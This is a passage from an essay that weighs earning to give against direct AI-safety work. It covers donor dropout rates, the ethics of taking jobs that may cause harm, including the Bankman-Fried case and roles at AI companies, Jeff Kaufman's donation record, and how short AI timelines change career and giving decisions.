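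Better pay elsewhere also draws people away from nonprofits. A researcher who moves from METR to Anthropic's safety team still counts as working in AI safety in alumni surveys, though METR loses her. If she later moves to a team that makes models more powerful, people who think that work is dangerous would consider that move worse than her leaving the field. Brooks's argument applies to her as much as to a trader, because her colleagues' wealth would depend on the company's success and she might come to see its interests as her own.

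### What a yearly dropout rate costs

Suppose Ben completes his first year on either path and then has the same chance of stopping in each later year. He would either donate $150,000 a year, with each donated dollar worth $1, or do direct work worth $300,000 a year.

| Yearly chance of stopping | Chance of lasting more than 20 years | Average years completed out of 20 | Donations | Direct work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
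| 0% | 100% | 20 | $3 million | $6 million |
| 5% | 36% | 12.8 | $1.9 million | $3.8 million |
| 15% | 4% | 6.4 | $960,000 | $1.9 million |

The average number of years is (1 − (1 − d)²⁰) ÷ d, where d is the yearly chance of stopping. Raising that chance from 5% to 15% halves what Ben achieves on either path. If it is the same on both paths, direct work is still worth twice as much. Earning to give matches direct work only if Ben has a 15% yearly chance of leaving direct work and a 5% yearly chance of stopping his donations. No study supports a gap that large in either direction.

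The size of the difference also depends on the length of the period. If advanced AI arrives in five years and only the work before then counts, Ben completes an average of 4.5 years at 5% and 3.7 at 15%, a difference of less than a fifth.

A constant rate is also too pessimistic about people who have already stayed for a long time. Over 20 years, the average pledger in Giving What We Can's records donates for about 6.2 years, almost the same as someone with a constant 15% yearly chance of stopping. Over 35 years, the pledger donates for 10.4 years and the other person for only 6.6, because about a quarter of pledgers keep recording gifts. In Todd's much more optimistic illustration for the most engaged members, 10% leave in the first five years, 7% of the rest leave in the next five, and 15% of those remaining leave over the following 20, so about 70% stay for their whole careers.

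Dropout matters most for people who plan to do good later. Joey gives the example of someone who spends eight years building skills and credentials before moving to an altruistic job. If she has a 5% chance of losing interest each year, there is a 66% chance (0.95⁸) that she will still want the job after eight years. At 15%, the chance is 27%. Working at a nonprofit would build skills and do some good in the meantime.

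### Commitments that might help

The same problem affects donors who save now and give later. If Ben's savings grow by 5% a year and he has a 5% yearly chance of losing interest in giving, the two roughly cancel out. If that chance is 15%, $100,000 saved for ten years would produce an average donation of about $32,000 (100,000 × (1.05 × 0.85)¹⁰). *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, another forum post, therefore treats value drift as one reason to value future spending less, which favours giving sooner.

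Joey recommends a donor-advised fund for people who want to give but have not decided where. Donors cannot take money back once it is in the account, but those who lose interest in AI safety can still leave it there for decades or give it to their old university. These accounts also generally pay only registered charities, so they are a poor choice for anyone who plans to support lobbying groups or candidates.

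An automatic donation from each month's pay reaches a chosen charity straight away, but the donor can cancel it at any time. Joey suggests that donors ask their employer to send the money before it reaches their bank account, so that continuing to give takes no effort.

A pledge relies on conscience and on what other people will think. Most Giving What We Can pledgers eventually stop recording gifts, but nobody knows how many would have given without the pledge. About one in ten of the organisation's temporary Trial Pledges leads to a 10% pledge. Whitfield suggests that people who try the temporary pledge first may be more likely to keep the 10% pledge, but has not tested this.

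Direct workers can commit themselves by acquiring skills that are useful mainly for altruistic work. Joey gives the example of a degree in development economics instead of general economics. Specializing this way makes it harder to drift into an ordinary career, but also harder to change paths for good reasons. An AI safety researcher who learns only what one nonprofit needs would struggle to switch to earning to give if the field ran short of money.

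## Ethical arguments: earning money in jobs that may cause harm

The break-even formula subtracts H, the harm a well-paid job does, from the good its donations do, as if one could offset the other. In 1973 the British philosopher Bernard Williams published an example that casts doubt on such calculations. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. His health is poor, he cannot find work, and his wife's job is a strain on their small children. An older colleague can get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that the post will otherwise go to a chemist who has no such scruples and will do the research with more zeal.

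If only consequences matter, George should accept, since his family would have more money and the weapons would progress more slowly. Williams thought this was the wrong answer because it requires George to treat his deepest convictions as just one more consideration to weigh, which Williams called an attack on his integrity.

### MacAskill's argument for taking the job

MacAskill's 2014 paper, which introduced Sophie, also argues that it is often better to take a morally controversial job and donate the pay than to take a harmless job and donate less. His examples of controversial jobs are those at oil and arms companies and in some kinds of financial speculation. Suppose an oil company offers Sophie a post as an engineer, and no other job would pay her as much. The argument has six steps:

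1. Well-paid jobs attract more applicants than there are posts. If Sophie refuses, someone else will become the engineer.
2. Sophie would do no more harm than that person. She might do less, because she cares about the climate and a typical oil engineer does not.
3. She would donate much of her pay to the best charities she knows, and the other engineer would donate little.
4. So nobody is worse off if she takes the job, and the people her donations help are better off. If the people most at risk from climate change understood this, they would all ask her to take it.
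5. Some jobs change who suffers. A wheat speculator makes different trades from the person she displaces, and so hurts different people. But she does not intend the harm, and large enough donations can justify it.
6. The job does not betray Sophie's convictions, either because she has none against oil companies or because those she has rest on a mistake.

When taking the job leaves nobody worse off, MacAskill compares the choice with another of Williams's examples. A captain is about to have 20 prisoners shot, but will free 19 of them if a visitor named Jim shoots one. Williams agreed that Jim should probably do it, but thought it should trouble him more than it would if only the number of lives mattered.

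### Objections

#### Integrity

MacAskill grants that George may have a strong reason to refuse, but he thinks most graduates, unlike George, have not yet formed deep commitments against any industry. Others object to an industry only because of its effects. A climate campaigner who hates oil companies because they warm the planet should take a job at one if her donations would prevent more warming than her work causes. MacAskill's example is Friedrich Engels, who hated his job at a capitalist firm but kept it to pay for Karl Marx's research and printing.

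Engels is a good example because his firm was one of thousands, and capitalism would have lasted just as long without it. His case is less reassuring for someone who joins one of the few companies that determine how fast the thing she opposes advances. She needs to know that her donations would prevent more harm than her work causes, and the sixth step assumes that she can find out.

#### Complicity

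Someone who takes part in a wrong can share the blame even if it would have happened without her. If ten soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same moment, each can truthfully say that the prisoner would have died anyway, but together they killed him.

MacAskill defends earning to give in jobs that may cause harm with the example of Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. He argues that almost everyone admires Schindler, so working for an evil organisation cannot always be wrong. But Schindler deliberately ran his factories badly, and few people who earn to give plan to do their jobs badly.

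Replaceability cannot be a complete excuse either. MacAskill rules out working as a contract killer, although a contract killer can be as replaceable as anyone else. He gives practical reasons, such as the damage to the reputation of earning to give, and says that the moral reasons against such jobs are also much stronger. His argument therefore relies on the harm being unintended as well as on someone else being ready to cause it.

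#### Imperfect replacement

An extra worker usually raises employment in an industry by a fraction of a job, so she is responsible for part of the harm that a job there does. Her share is larger if she is good at the work. When 80,000 Hours moved away from simple replaceability arguments in 2015, it pointed out that people who suit a job well are probably not especially replaceable.

This is a problem for earning to give, because the people with the most to donate are often the hardest to replace. A company that pays someone $1 million a year presumably doubts that it could find someone as good for $200,000. High pay sometimes reflects luck or a rich industry instead, but it is still some evidence that the employee makes a difference to what the company does.

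#### Harm that donations cannot offset

Most people think causing a harm matters more, morally, than providing a benefit of the same size. MacAskill accepts this, and thinks it would be wrong to bomb a factory if this killed 100 civilians and saved 101. His fifth step therefore requires the donations to do much more good than the job does harm. How much more is a matter of judgement, and 80,000 Hours has suggested figures.

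### What 80,000 Hours advises

MacAskill also co-wrote *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, a more cautious article that 80,000 Hours first published in 2017. It argues that taking a job whose direct effects are seriously harmful is a mistake in the vast majority of cases, even if the benefits seem greater than the harms.

One argument against taking a harmful job to earn money for donations rests on five reasons. The job may violate people's rights. It may have hidden costs, such as damage to the worker's character or to the reputation of a whole movement. People who expect an unusually large benefit are usually too optimistic, especially if they would gain money or status themselves. Nobody can be certain that only consequences matter, and only 24% of professional philosophers in one survey accepted or leaned towards that view. Finally, there is often a similar job that is harmless and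 almost as good.

80,000 Hours does not rule out every harmful job. Its rough impression of the philosophical literature is that many people would accept a serious harm if the benefits were 100 times larger. People who care mostly about consequences might accept a ratio of ten, and strict believers in moral rules might require one over 1,000. If the harm is a side effect, a ratio of two to five may be enough. But when the ratio is below 100, 80,000 Hours also asks whether the job uses people as a means, harms them without their consent, exploits them or is unjust. If so, it thinks refusing is probably best.

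In the worked example, a finance worker earns $200,000 a year and gives $50,000 to a charity that distributes malaria nets. 80,000 Hours estimates that a dollar spent on nets does as much good as $80 given to a random American, so the donation is worth $4 million. It cites an estimate that a typical finance job costs the rest of the economy about $70,000 a year. On these figures, the donations do more than 50 times as much good as the job does harm, which is not quite enough to ignore the other questions. A hedge fund trader who wins money from other professional investors passes on those questions because the investors know the risks, but a banker who hid the risks of a mortgage from the borrower does not.

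A donor to AI safety cannot repeat this calculation, because nobody knows how many dollars given to a random American would do as much good as a dollar of safety research. Without the factor of 80, the same worker's $50,000 would be less than the $70,000 of harm.

The article also lists jobs that probably do too much harm however much the worker donates, including weapons development, factory farming and marketing tobacco or gambling. 80,000 Hours warns that it did not research the list thoroughly. It also rules out some actions in any job, such as committing fraud while earning to give.

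### Sam Bankman-Fried

Fraud is on the list because of Bankman-Fried. He was a physics student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, interested in animal welfare, when MacAskill met him in 2012 and told him about earning to give. He joined the trading firm Jane Street and gave away about half his pay. He founded his own trading firm, Alameda Research, in 2017 and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019. By early 2022, magazines estimated his wealth at over $20 billion, and he had promised to give almost all of it away.

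FTX let Alameda take deposits that customers believed the exchange was holding, and the money went to investments, loan repayments, property and political donations. When customers rushed to withdraw in November 2022, about $8 billion was missing. A year later a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The bankruptcy lawyers eventually recovered enough for most customers to get back what their accounts had been worth when FTX collapsed, but the judge did not accept that as an excuse, because Bankman-Fried had gambled with their money.

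It is hard to know how sincere he was. He spent some of the money on private jets and a luxury penthouse in the Bahamas, according to Transformer. In messages to a Vox journalist just after the collapse, he agreed that his talk about ethics had been largely a front, though he later said he had meant something narrower. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified he had told her that rules against lying and stealing did not fit his moral views, because what mattered was the greatest good for the greatest number.

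If Ellison was right, this is the kind of reasoning 80,000 Hours warns about. Bankman-Fried thought the benefits were enormous, stood to gain wealth and influence himself, and underestimated the hidden harms. If he was insincere, the case is weaker evidence about people who really want to give, but it shows that a public promise to donate can win trust for a dishonest person. MacAskill's advice that donors announce their plans did not help here, because the promise made Bankman-Fried look more trustworthy to customers and charities.

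The case does not show how often earning to give leads to crime, and thousands of people have donated part of their pay without stealing anything. It is more relevant to founders than to salaried software engineers, who cannot lend themselves customers' deposits. The argument that donors should take more risk than selfish people applies to their own income and does not justify risking customers' money. Because a few very rich donors provide most of the money, one of them can also do more damage to the causes he supports than a thousand ordinary donors.

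### AI companies, chips and shares

If someone earns to give at an AI company to fund AI safety, the company may speed up the danger that her donations are supposed to reduce.

Engineers at chip companies face a similar but less direct problem. Better chips help every AI company, careful or careless, and the engineers have no say in how anyone uses the chips. Investors have less reason for concern. When a donor buys shares on the stock market, the money goes to whoever sold them, and one purchase hardly moves the price. But if she buys newly issued shares, as in a private funding round, the company can spend her money on computing power.

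#### How far one worker changes the pace

As a rough illustration, suppose that a year's work by all 5,300 of Anthropic's employees makes advanced AI arrive three months sooner (an invented figure), and that the AI safety field loses the work it would have done in those months. Funders expect to give the field $1.8 billion in 2026, so three months of its work costs $450 million, or about $85,000 per Anthropic employee.

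Suppose Ben could donate $600,000 a year if he worked there, compared with $150,000 from his present job. He has to weigh the harm against the extra $450,000, because he could donate the other $150,000 without joining.

| Ben's role | Harm per year | Extra donations divided by harm |
|---|---|---|
| Average employee whom the company could not have replaced | $85,000 | 5.3 |
| Average employee whose replacement would have done 70% as much | $25,000 | 18 |
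| Researcher who speeds up AI as much as 20 average employees, and whose replacement would have done 70% as much | $510,000 | 0.9 |

None of the ratios is near 100. The first two would be high enough for a harm that is only a side effect, but the people advanced AI puts at risk have not consented to that risk, so by 80,000 Hours' test Ben should probably refuse the job. In the last case, his job does more harm than his extra donations do good, so the donations could not make up for the harm even if offsetting it were acceptable.

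The harm could easily be larger. If the staff bring AI forward by a year instead of three months, every ratio falls to a quarter of its value. Using the safety field's budget to value the lost time also understates the harm, since governments and the public would have used that time too. And if the next dollar to AI safety does less good than the average one, Ben's extra $450,000 is worth less than it appears.

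On the other hand, some people think a careful company does good by staying ahead, in which case H is negative. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that companies can take costly precautions only if they have a lead over their competitors. He thinks that if the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. The AI company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says this did not influence his views.

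Ben's case differs from George's here. George would slow the weapons research by taking the job, because he would be less zealous than his rival, whereas Ben would slow AI down only if he did his job worse than his replacement would, and then he would probably lose it.

#### Safety work and other work

A safety researcher at an AI company can justify the job by the research itself, while a colleague who writes billing software can justify hers only by her donations. Billing software is not directly related to research, but it brings in revenue that pays for larger models.

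The line is not always clear, because safety research can make a model easier to sell. Still, the researcher should ask whether her work does more to make AI safer than to speed the company up. The billing engineer should ask how much she speeds the company up, and whether she could donate nearly as much from a job in another industry.

#### Shares and silence

Pay in shares can make it harder for employees to judge fairly whether their work is harmful, because someone who concludes that her company is dangerous may lose a fortune by acting on it. *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026) describes how Jacob Coxon, who worked on training new models, left Anthropic in September 2026, two months before he would have owned his first shares. Coxon said that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. That made his warning more credible, but few people will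 give up so much.

Some employees speak out despite holding shares. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, important staff still at Anthropic publicly supported Coxon's warning. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team there and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%. But many safety staff keep quiet. Ishual and Bagiński, in *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, argue that many people who join AI companies to work on safety think the race between companies is unacceptably dangerous and would prefer a ban, and urge them to say so publicly.

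Shares may also influence where employees donate. Transformer quotes a prediction that donors from the industry will hesitate to oppose the companies that made them rich, and will prefer charities that suit their interests. According to Transformer, groups that want to halt AI development, such as PauseAI, are unlikely to get much of the money from Anthropic's shares, whereas groups whose work makes the company look responsible may get a lot. Critics could also portray a group that takes this money as a lobbyist for Anthropic's shareholders. If Ben gave his extra $450,000 to a group that his employer found convenient, the donation might reduce the risk by less than he hoped.

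### Should safety-minded staff leave?

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025), a philosopher, explained why he was leaving Coefficient after almost seven years to help write the document that sets out how Anthropic's AI model, Claude, should behave. He thought that AI had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future and that no company had an adequate plan to prevent this. He also thought that a wiser world would not allow Anthropic to build superintelligence at all.

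He joined anyway because he thought he could do more good there than elsewhere. He believed Anthropic was probably good for the world on balance, since it can set an example of careful testing and support regulation, though he was less sure of this than he would have liked. He did not think his decision depended on this, because a person can do good work inside an organisation that does harm. He worried more that Anthropic already employed too many of the people who care about safety, and admitted that joining made this worse.

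Carlsmith also took some precautions. He agreed with Anthropic that he needed approval only to write about his work there, and could otherwise publish freely if he made clear that he was speaking for himself. He planned to live so that he could leave comfortably even if the company's shares lost their value. He already owned shares in other AI companies, and acknowledged that these could also bias him. The same precautions would help someone earning to give, but Carlsmith's main reason for joining, the value of his own work, would not apply to her.

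Less than a year later, in August 2026, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes colleagues who face much the same choice as George. If they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in an enormous harm. He wanted to show that outsiders can check what the companies do, which would give the companies more reason to slow down.

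In October, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He admits that he ignored warnings for years because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. He grants that safety-minded staff have real reasons to stay, such as access to information and resources that outsiders lack, but he thinks the companies' safety work is not slowing the race enough. He also rejects the argument that one company or country must win because the others would behave worse. Bengio runs LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safe AI and wants to recruit these staff. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, so it probably needed staff more than money.

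Scott Alexander then argued against the wider campaign for resignations, though not against Bengio by name. He called the strategy SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026) summarises his case in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander would most like the whole world to agree to a pause, but he thinks it probably won't. In that case, he thinks humanity's best chance may be for the leading companies to be full of people who care about safety. If those people all resign, that becomes less likely, and he thinks a pause may not become more likely either.

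Mowshowitz agrees that a pause may well fail, and he considers this Alexander's best point. But he thinks a few more resignations might help even if it does, and that people who quit and sound the alarm clearly raise awareness. Coxon's announcement supports the point about awareness, since it received more than 115 million views and led lawmakers to call for regulation. The hundredth resignation would probably attract much less attention.

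Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Alexander's plan has the same structure as the plans of people who openly want to dominate. Both rest on the assumption that we are the good guys and must therefore build dangerous AI before the bad guys do. Buterin has only medium confidence in his view. Alexander replied that he would first try for an agreement between governments, and then for a pause among the most careful companies. He defended supporting the better of two bad companies if both attempts fail, using comparisons that Pace (2026) rejects in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*.

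Even if Alexander is right, his argument hardly applies to Ben, because it concerns who makes decisions when AI becomes dangerous, and a billing engineer will not be making them. Ben's resignation would not alarm many people either. He should weigh how much his work speeds up the company against the extra money he could donate, counting only the money he would still be willing to give to his employer's critics.

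## Personal accounts: changing paths and giving sooner

Carlsmith and Benton explained their moves as they made them. Kaufman has published his household's income and donations for every year since 2008, so his record covers both earning to give and direct work.

| Year | Kaufman's job | Household income | Donations | Share given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Google, from April | $102,000 | $49,934 | 49% |
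| 2017 | Google, then Wave, then Google again | $289,000 | $142,000 | 49% |
| 2021 | Google | $782,000 | $400,000 | 51% |
| 2022 | Google until June, then biosecurity | $369,000 | $183,000 | 50% |
| 2023 | Biosecurity | $153,800 | $74,000 | 48% |
| 2024 | Biosecurity | $154,400 | $80,100 | 52% |
| 2025 | Biosecurity | $176,400 | $142,484 | 81% |

### From Google to a nonprofit

Kaufman first left Google in January 2017 for Wave, which makes software for sending money by phone, and was back by September. He returned so he could donate, although he already suspected that he could do more good in other ways. He explained in *Leaving Google, Joining the Nucleic Acid Observatory* (2022) that he had not found another job that suited him.

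By 2022 he thought his donations mattered less because the effective altruism movement had much more money than before. He had long been sceptical of work on existential risk because it was hard to tell whether it was succeeding, but he now saw projects in pandemic prevention where people could tell. He had also found a job in Boston that he could do in person.

The move took 11 weeks. A weekend with friends in late March set him thinking, and one of them, who worked at 80,000 Hours, followed up by email. He asked a contact at Open Philanthropy for advice, read about biosecurity through May, and talked to three organisations he was strongly considering. He gave notice on 24 May, 11 days before choosing one, because he knew that with three good options he was unlikely to stay at Google.

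FTX collapsed five months later, taking with it much of the money that had been his first reason for leaving. He stayed in biosecurity, where his other two reasons still applied.

The couple gave about $277,000 a year from 2018 to 2021 and about $77,000 a year in 2023 and 2024. By the break-even formula, counting a donated dollar as worth a dollar, the move did more good if his work was worth at least $200,000 a year more than it cost. Kaufman (2026), in *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*, thinks the change was well worth it. He writes that money can make important work possible, but many projects mainly need dedicated people to start them, and he would like others to switch too.

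He has not put a number on the impact of his own work. Replying to a reader of a later post, he listed some of what he would need to know: how likely someone is to engineer a pathogen, how much sooner his team would detect it, how much harm the earlier warning would prevent, and whether the team discourages others from working on the problem. Nobody can answer most of these questions with any confidence.

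Kaufman's record is unusually reliable because he writes down his plans and later checks them. In 2018, for example, he guessed he might move to direct work around 2028, when college costs would act like a 100% tax on any extra pay. He moved six years earlier, for other reasons. But his record cannot show how often such moves succeed. He had ten years' experience as a software engineer, friends at 80,000 Hours and three organisations to choose from, and few people who want direct work have all of these. People whose moves failed also have less reason to publish.

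### The case for giving sooner

In 2025 the couple donated $142,484, about half of which came from $72,000 they took out of their savings. About $50,000 each went to the Secure AI Project and the American Security Fund, and GiveWell, Tarbell and two other AI groups shared the other $42,000. The total leaves out $29,200 that the couple gave to political candidates and the salary that Kaufman gave up.

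One reason for the increase was that he expected Anthropic's staff to donate. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, Kaufman (2025) imagines that he has $200,000 to donate and that other people will give his preferred charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year. If he splits his donation evenly, the charity gets $1.1 million this year and $10.1 million next year. Giving the second $100,000 now instead would raise this year's budget by 9% and lower next year's by only 1%. He wished he had given more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began to fund it, and did not want to repeat that mistake.

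If each doubling of the charity's budget does the same amount of good, that $100,000 does nearly nine times as much good this year as it would next year. This is a far steeper discount than the 16% a year that leaders gave in 2018.

Kaufman named the main risks, which are that Anthropic might fail, or that its staff might wait years to sell their shares or might prefer other causes. The table keeps his figures of $200,000 and $1 million for this year but varies how much other people give next year.

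| Others give next year | What might explain it | Giving everything now, compared with splitting it |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Kaufman's example | 73% more good |
| $3 million | Part of the money comes late or goes elsewhere | 42% more good |
| $1 million | All of it does | 4% less good |
| $300,000 | An existing funder cuts back | 52% less good |

If the new money never comes, he loses very little by giving early, so he should give everything now if there is even a 10% chance of the $10 million and nothing would otherwise change. A fall in funding is a much bigger risk, because he would have nothing left to fill the gap. With the fall in the last row, he would lose more than two and a half times what he gains in the first. Many of the field's donors depend on the price of AI shares, so there is a case for keeping some money back.

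#### How the forecast turned out

When Kaufman wrote, a prediction market's median date for Anthropic's listing was June 2027, and people were discussing a valuation of $300 billion. The company listed seven months before that date, at five times that valuation, but its founders and most of its staff still cannot sell the bulk of their shares. Transformer notes that billionaires have usually turned to charity long after their companies listed, often in retirement, although Facebook's founders started their foundations around the time it listed.

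Funding for AI safety still rose because other funders grew. They expected to give more than three times as much in 2026 as in 2025, so the $3 million row best fits a group they support. The $1 million row may be a better fit for a group they avoid.

The money may also go to other causes. According to Pollard, Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell, which mostly funds global health, to $1 billion in July. People who donate to malaria charities therefore have a similar reason to give early, but donors to a campaign for pausing AI have much less reason to.

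Not every charity can spend ten times as much as it did the year before. Kaufman had found at his own project that growth takes time. *How not to fundraise from Anthropic staff* tells charities that many donors want to give now to work that could absorb two to three times as much money next year. If Kaufman's charity could use at most $3 million next year, his second $100,000 would achieve nothing by then, and giving everything now would do 91% more good than splitting it. But if the charity has no one to manage new staff this year, an early gift will sit in its bank account. The best early gifts pay for a manager, a recruiter or a plan for growth.

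#### Spending savings while they matter

By May 2026 Kaufman had come to think the Anthropic money was the less important reason. He expected very powerful AI soon and wanted to influence how it went. He thought his savings would be mostly useless if AI went very badly, and that he wouldn't need them if it went very well because the world would be so rich. They would improve his family's life only if AI turned out not to matter much, which he thought increasingly unlikely.

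For 2028 he gave about a 10% chance to a disaster, 10% to a very good outcome and 35% to a strange world that is neither, and warned readers not to put much weight on these numbers. In the remaining 45%, the world will not have changed substantially by then, so his savings could still matter for some years. He and Wise have money to fall back on if he is wrong. After paying off their house they would have about $1 million left, and they receive $4,800 a month in rent from tenants. They planned to stop paying into their retirement accounts and expected to have given away their other savings by 2028. A donor with no house or pension who copied them would take a much bigger risk.

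#### Gifts that large donors cannot make

In June 2026, Kaufman found another way to avoid competing with the new donors. He decided to make gifts to political candidates his main form of giving, because legal caps and the rules of donor-advised funds keep most of the new money away from candidates (Kaufman 2026, *Coming Around To Political Donations*).

The couple had given $14,000 to Alex Bores, a New York politician who supports AI regulation. Bores lost his primary for Congress that month, 35% to 39%. One reader calculated that outside groups had spent $27 million for and against him, or about $270 per vote, so he probably didn't lose for lack of money. Another thought political gifts were harder to judge than GiveWell's recommendations, because campaigners keep their best information private. Kaufman relies on a working group that ranks candidates. He found the change a little depressing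 because it took him further from helping the world's poorest people.

### When few earning years may remain

The exchange between Celeste and Nottingham began soon after Kaufman's post on giving early, which Nottingham cited. Celeste's advice to earn and donate relies partly on living costs staying fairly constant, so that small rises in pay produce large rises in giving. In Celeste's example, someone in London who spends €45,000 a year can donate €10,000 from a take-home salary of €55,000, and €55,000 from a salary of €100,000.

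That extra money comes only after years of building a career. If AI takes over her job within the two to six years that Nottingham expects, she might never reach the higher salary. Four years at the lower salary would produce only €40,000 in donations.

Nottingham also objects to Celeste's exception for geniuses and saints. Earnings are just as unequal as other achievements, so on this view earning to give makes sense only for people who aim to donate above some lifetime threshold. In the comments Nottingham guessed that the threshold might be anywhere from $500,000 to $10 million. Ben would donate $300,000 to $900,000 in two to six years, which could be above or below the lowest figure but is far below the highest.

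Celeste accepted that Anthropic's billions weakened the case for earning to give. But she was not convinced that AI would transform the world soon, and she pointed out that a well-paid engineer could fund people's careers in AI safety.

Forecasts have moved towards Nottingham's view. In May 2026, Todd told Qureshi on the 80,000 Hours podcast that forecasters with good records put the chance of AI starting to automate AI research that year at about 10%. Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at 60%. Some forecasters have since moved their dates earlier.

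But automating AI research might not end a software engineer's salary right away. Todd pointed to American radiologists, who earn around $500,000 a year although AI reads images well, because only about a third of their work is reading images. He also cited a model by Epoch AI in which wages rise tenfold after AI can do everything people can, then crash years later once companies are using it everywhere. If that is right, Ben could donate more than ever for a few years, but other donors would be richer too, so each dollar he gave would achieve less.

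Short timelines also weaken the case for long preparation. Suppose Ben quits his job to retrain, and both his salary and his usefulness in direct work will end in a few years. He can donate $150,000 a year or do direct work worth $300,000 a year, so direct work is better only if retraining takes less than half the time left. That means less than one year if he has two years left, and less than three if he has six. A five-year doctorate is worthwhile only if he has more than ten. The same reasoning counts against spending years on a business degree to donate more later.

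Nottingham therefore suggests developing skills and experience that will still be useful alongside AI, such as good judgement, management experience and familiarity with the newest systems. A well-paid job that teaches these things may still be worth taking, even if it allows only small donations.

### Earning and investing first

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from the same forecasts. In *Could this be an unusually good time to Earn To Give?*, a military officer with four years' service considers taking a finance job that might pay £250,000 a year. He expects AI to eliminate many office jobs by 2030 while making shareholders enormously rich. He argues that people without assets by then may never acquire any, so an altruist who buys shares now could later save many people from destitution. He thinks direct work is the better choice for anyone with a clear route into it. His own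 alternative to finance was managing operations at an organisation concerned with the long-term future.

One reader replied that if he was right about AI, the next five to ten years would determine whether it went well, so the time to donate or do safety work was now. Another calculated that if he started with £50,000, saved £110,000 a year from a £300,000 salary and earned 10% on it, he would have about £635,000 after four years. This would put him at about the 92nd percentile of wealth in Britain, and the reader guessed that more than 500 people in effective altruism would be richer.

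Tax relief makes waiting look even worse. A third reader calculated that with a salary of £250,000 he could live on £45,000, pay £20,000 in tax and donate £185,000. Over four years he would donate £740,000, more than the £635,000 he would have by investing. The investment figure even assumes a higher salary and includes his original £50,000. Investing is better only if shares return far more than 10% a year and money is still useful afterwards.

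The officer conceded that his plan makes sense only for someone fairly optimistic that AI will do what people intend and pessimistic about how governments will share its benefits. He and Kaufman mainly disagree about the strange futures to which Kaufman gave a 35% chance. Kaufman doubts that moderately larger savings would help much in a bad future that people survive, whereas the officer thinks that is when they would help most. The plan offers little to a donor who wants to reduce the risk of catastrophe, because she has to give before the danger arrives.

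One reader replied that they had met a "shocking" number of people who said they were earning to give but donated little, particularly in AI safety. The reader thought people should be suspicious whenever the best way to help the world is to get rich.

### How 80,000 Hours' advice changed

The friend whose email helped persuade Kaufman to leave Google worked for the organisation that had made earning to give famous. In its early years, MacAskill wrote an article urging people who wanted to save the world to work on Wall Street instead of at a charity. *Earning to give vs altruistic career choice revisited*, an early critique, quotes his example of how much a donor's choice of charity matters. Providing one blind person with a guide dog costs about $40,000, while curing someone of trachoma, an infection that can cause blindness, costs less than $25. The argument is strongest where someone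 has measured the results, as with trachoma, and nobody has done that for AI safety.

By July 2015, 80,000 Hours (2015) was calling it a misconception that the organisation focused mostly on earning to give, and said the share of people it thought should do so had fallen. Its example of a better path was Norman Borlaug, an agricultural scientist who did not become rich but whose research saved millions of lives. 80,000 Hours' figure of 15% came from a staff poll, in which MacAskill answered 15% and Todd 20%.

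Even then, few people planned to earn to give. *Should you switch away from earning to give* reports that only 10% of attendees at that year's main effective altruism conference had it as their long-term plan. It also reports that organisations, on average, felt the shortage of people only slightly more than the shortage of money. The conference probably attracted people who already wanted direct work, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. But they suggest that the organisation was correcting its reputation more than changing its readers' plans.

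The correction then went too far. According to *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research*, some readers concluded that earning to give was a bad option for almost everyone, especially those who had never thought effective altruism was mainly about it. The same advice had to serve both these readers and those who had started from the opposite assumption. 80,000 Hours still thought earning to give was best for a substantial number of people, those with a comparative advantage in it.

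Other readers kept following ideas that 80,000 Hours had withdrawn. In *Dawn Drescher's Quick takes*, Drescher (2026) describes avoiding almost all jobs in effective altruism for 12 years, though many seemed like dream jobs. Drescher feared being hired by chance over a better candidate, who might then lose interest in doing good or even end up making AI more powerful. 80,000 Hours had this fear in mind when it apologised in 2015 for exaggerating replaceability. One person's story cannot show how many others stayed away, and surveys of staff and applicants would miss them.

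After 2015 the organisation shifted its emphasis to shortages of particular skills, and by 2026 to speed. Todd's book *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good* came out in May 2026. In the interview with Qureshi, he said people could move into work on AI risk within a few months, even without a technical background. He advised them to read the essential articles, take a short course, ask people at their target organisations how to become the best candidate, and produce a piece of work to show employers. He said many organisations most needed operations and communications staff.

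Moving that fast will be harder for many people than Todd suggests, since Coefficient received more than 150 applications for each job in its spring round. The advice is more realistic for someone with Kaufman's experience than for a new graduate. Todd describes three scenarios, from AI that outperforms people at most tasks by 2029 to a plateau that lasts decades. He also thinks a senior official should plan for the first more than a new graduate should, because the official already has influence to use.

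The interview summary lists donating now among the things people can do without changing careers, along with spreading ideas and building political support for a pause. The example it gives is METR, which has about 30 potentially valuable projects but enough staff for only one or two each quarter, so finishing them all would take about four to seven and a half years. METR is short of people rather than money, so someone able to run one of those projects would speed up the work more than another donor would.
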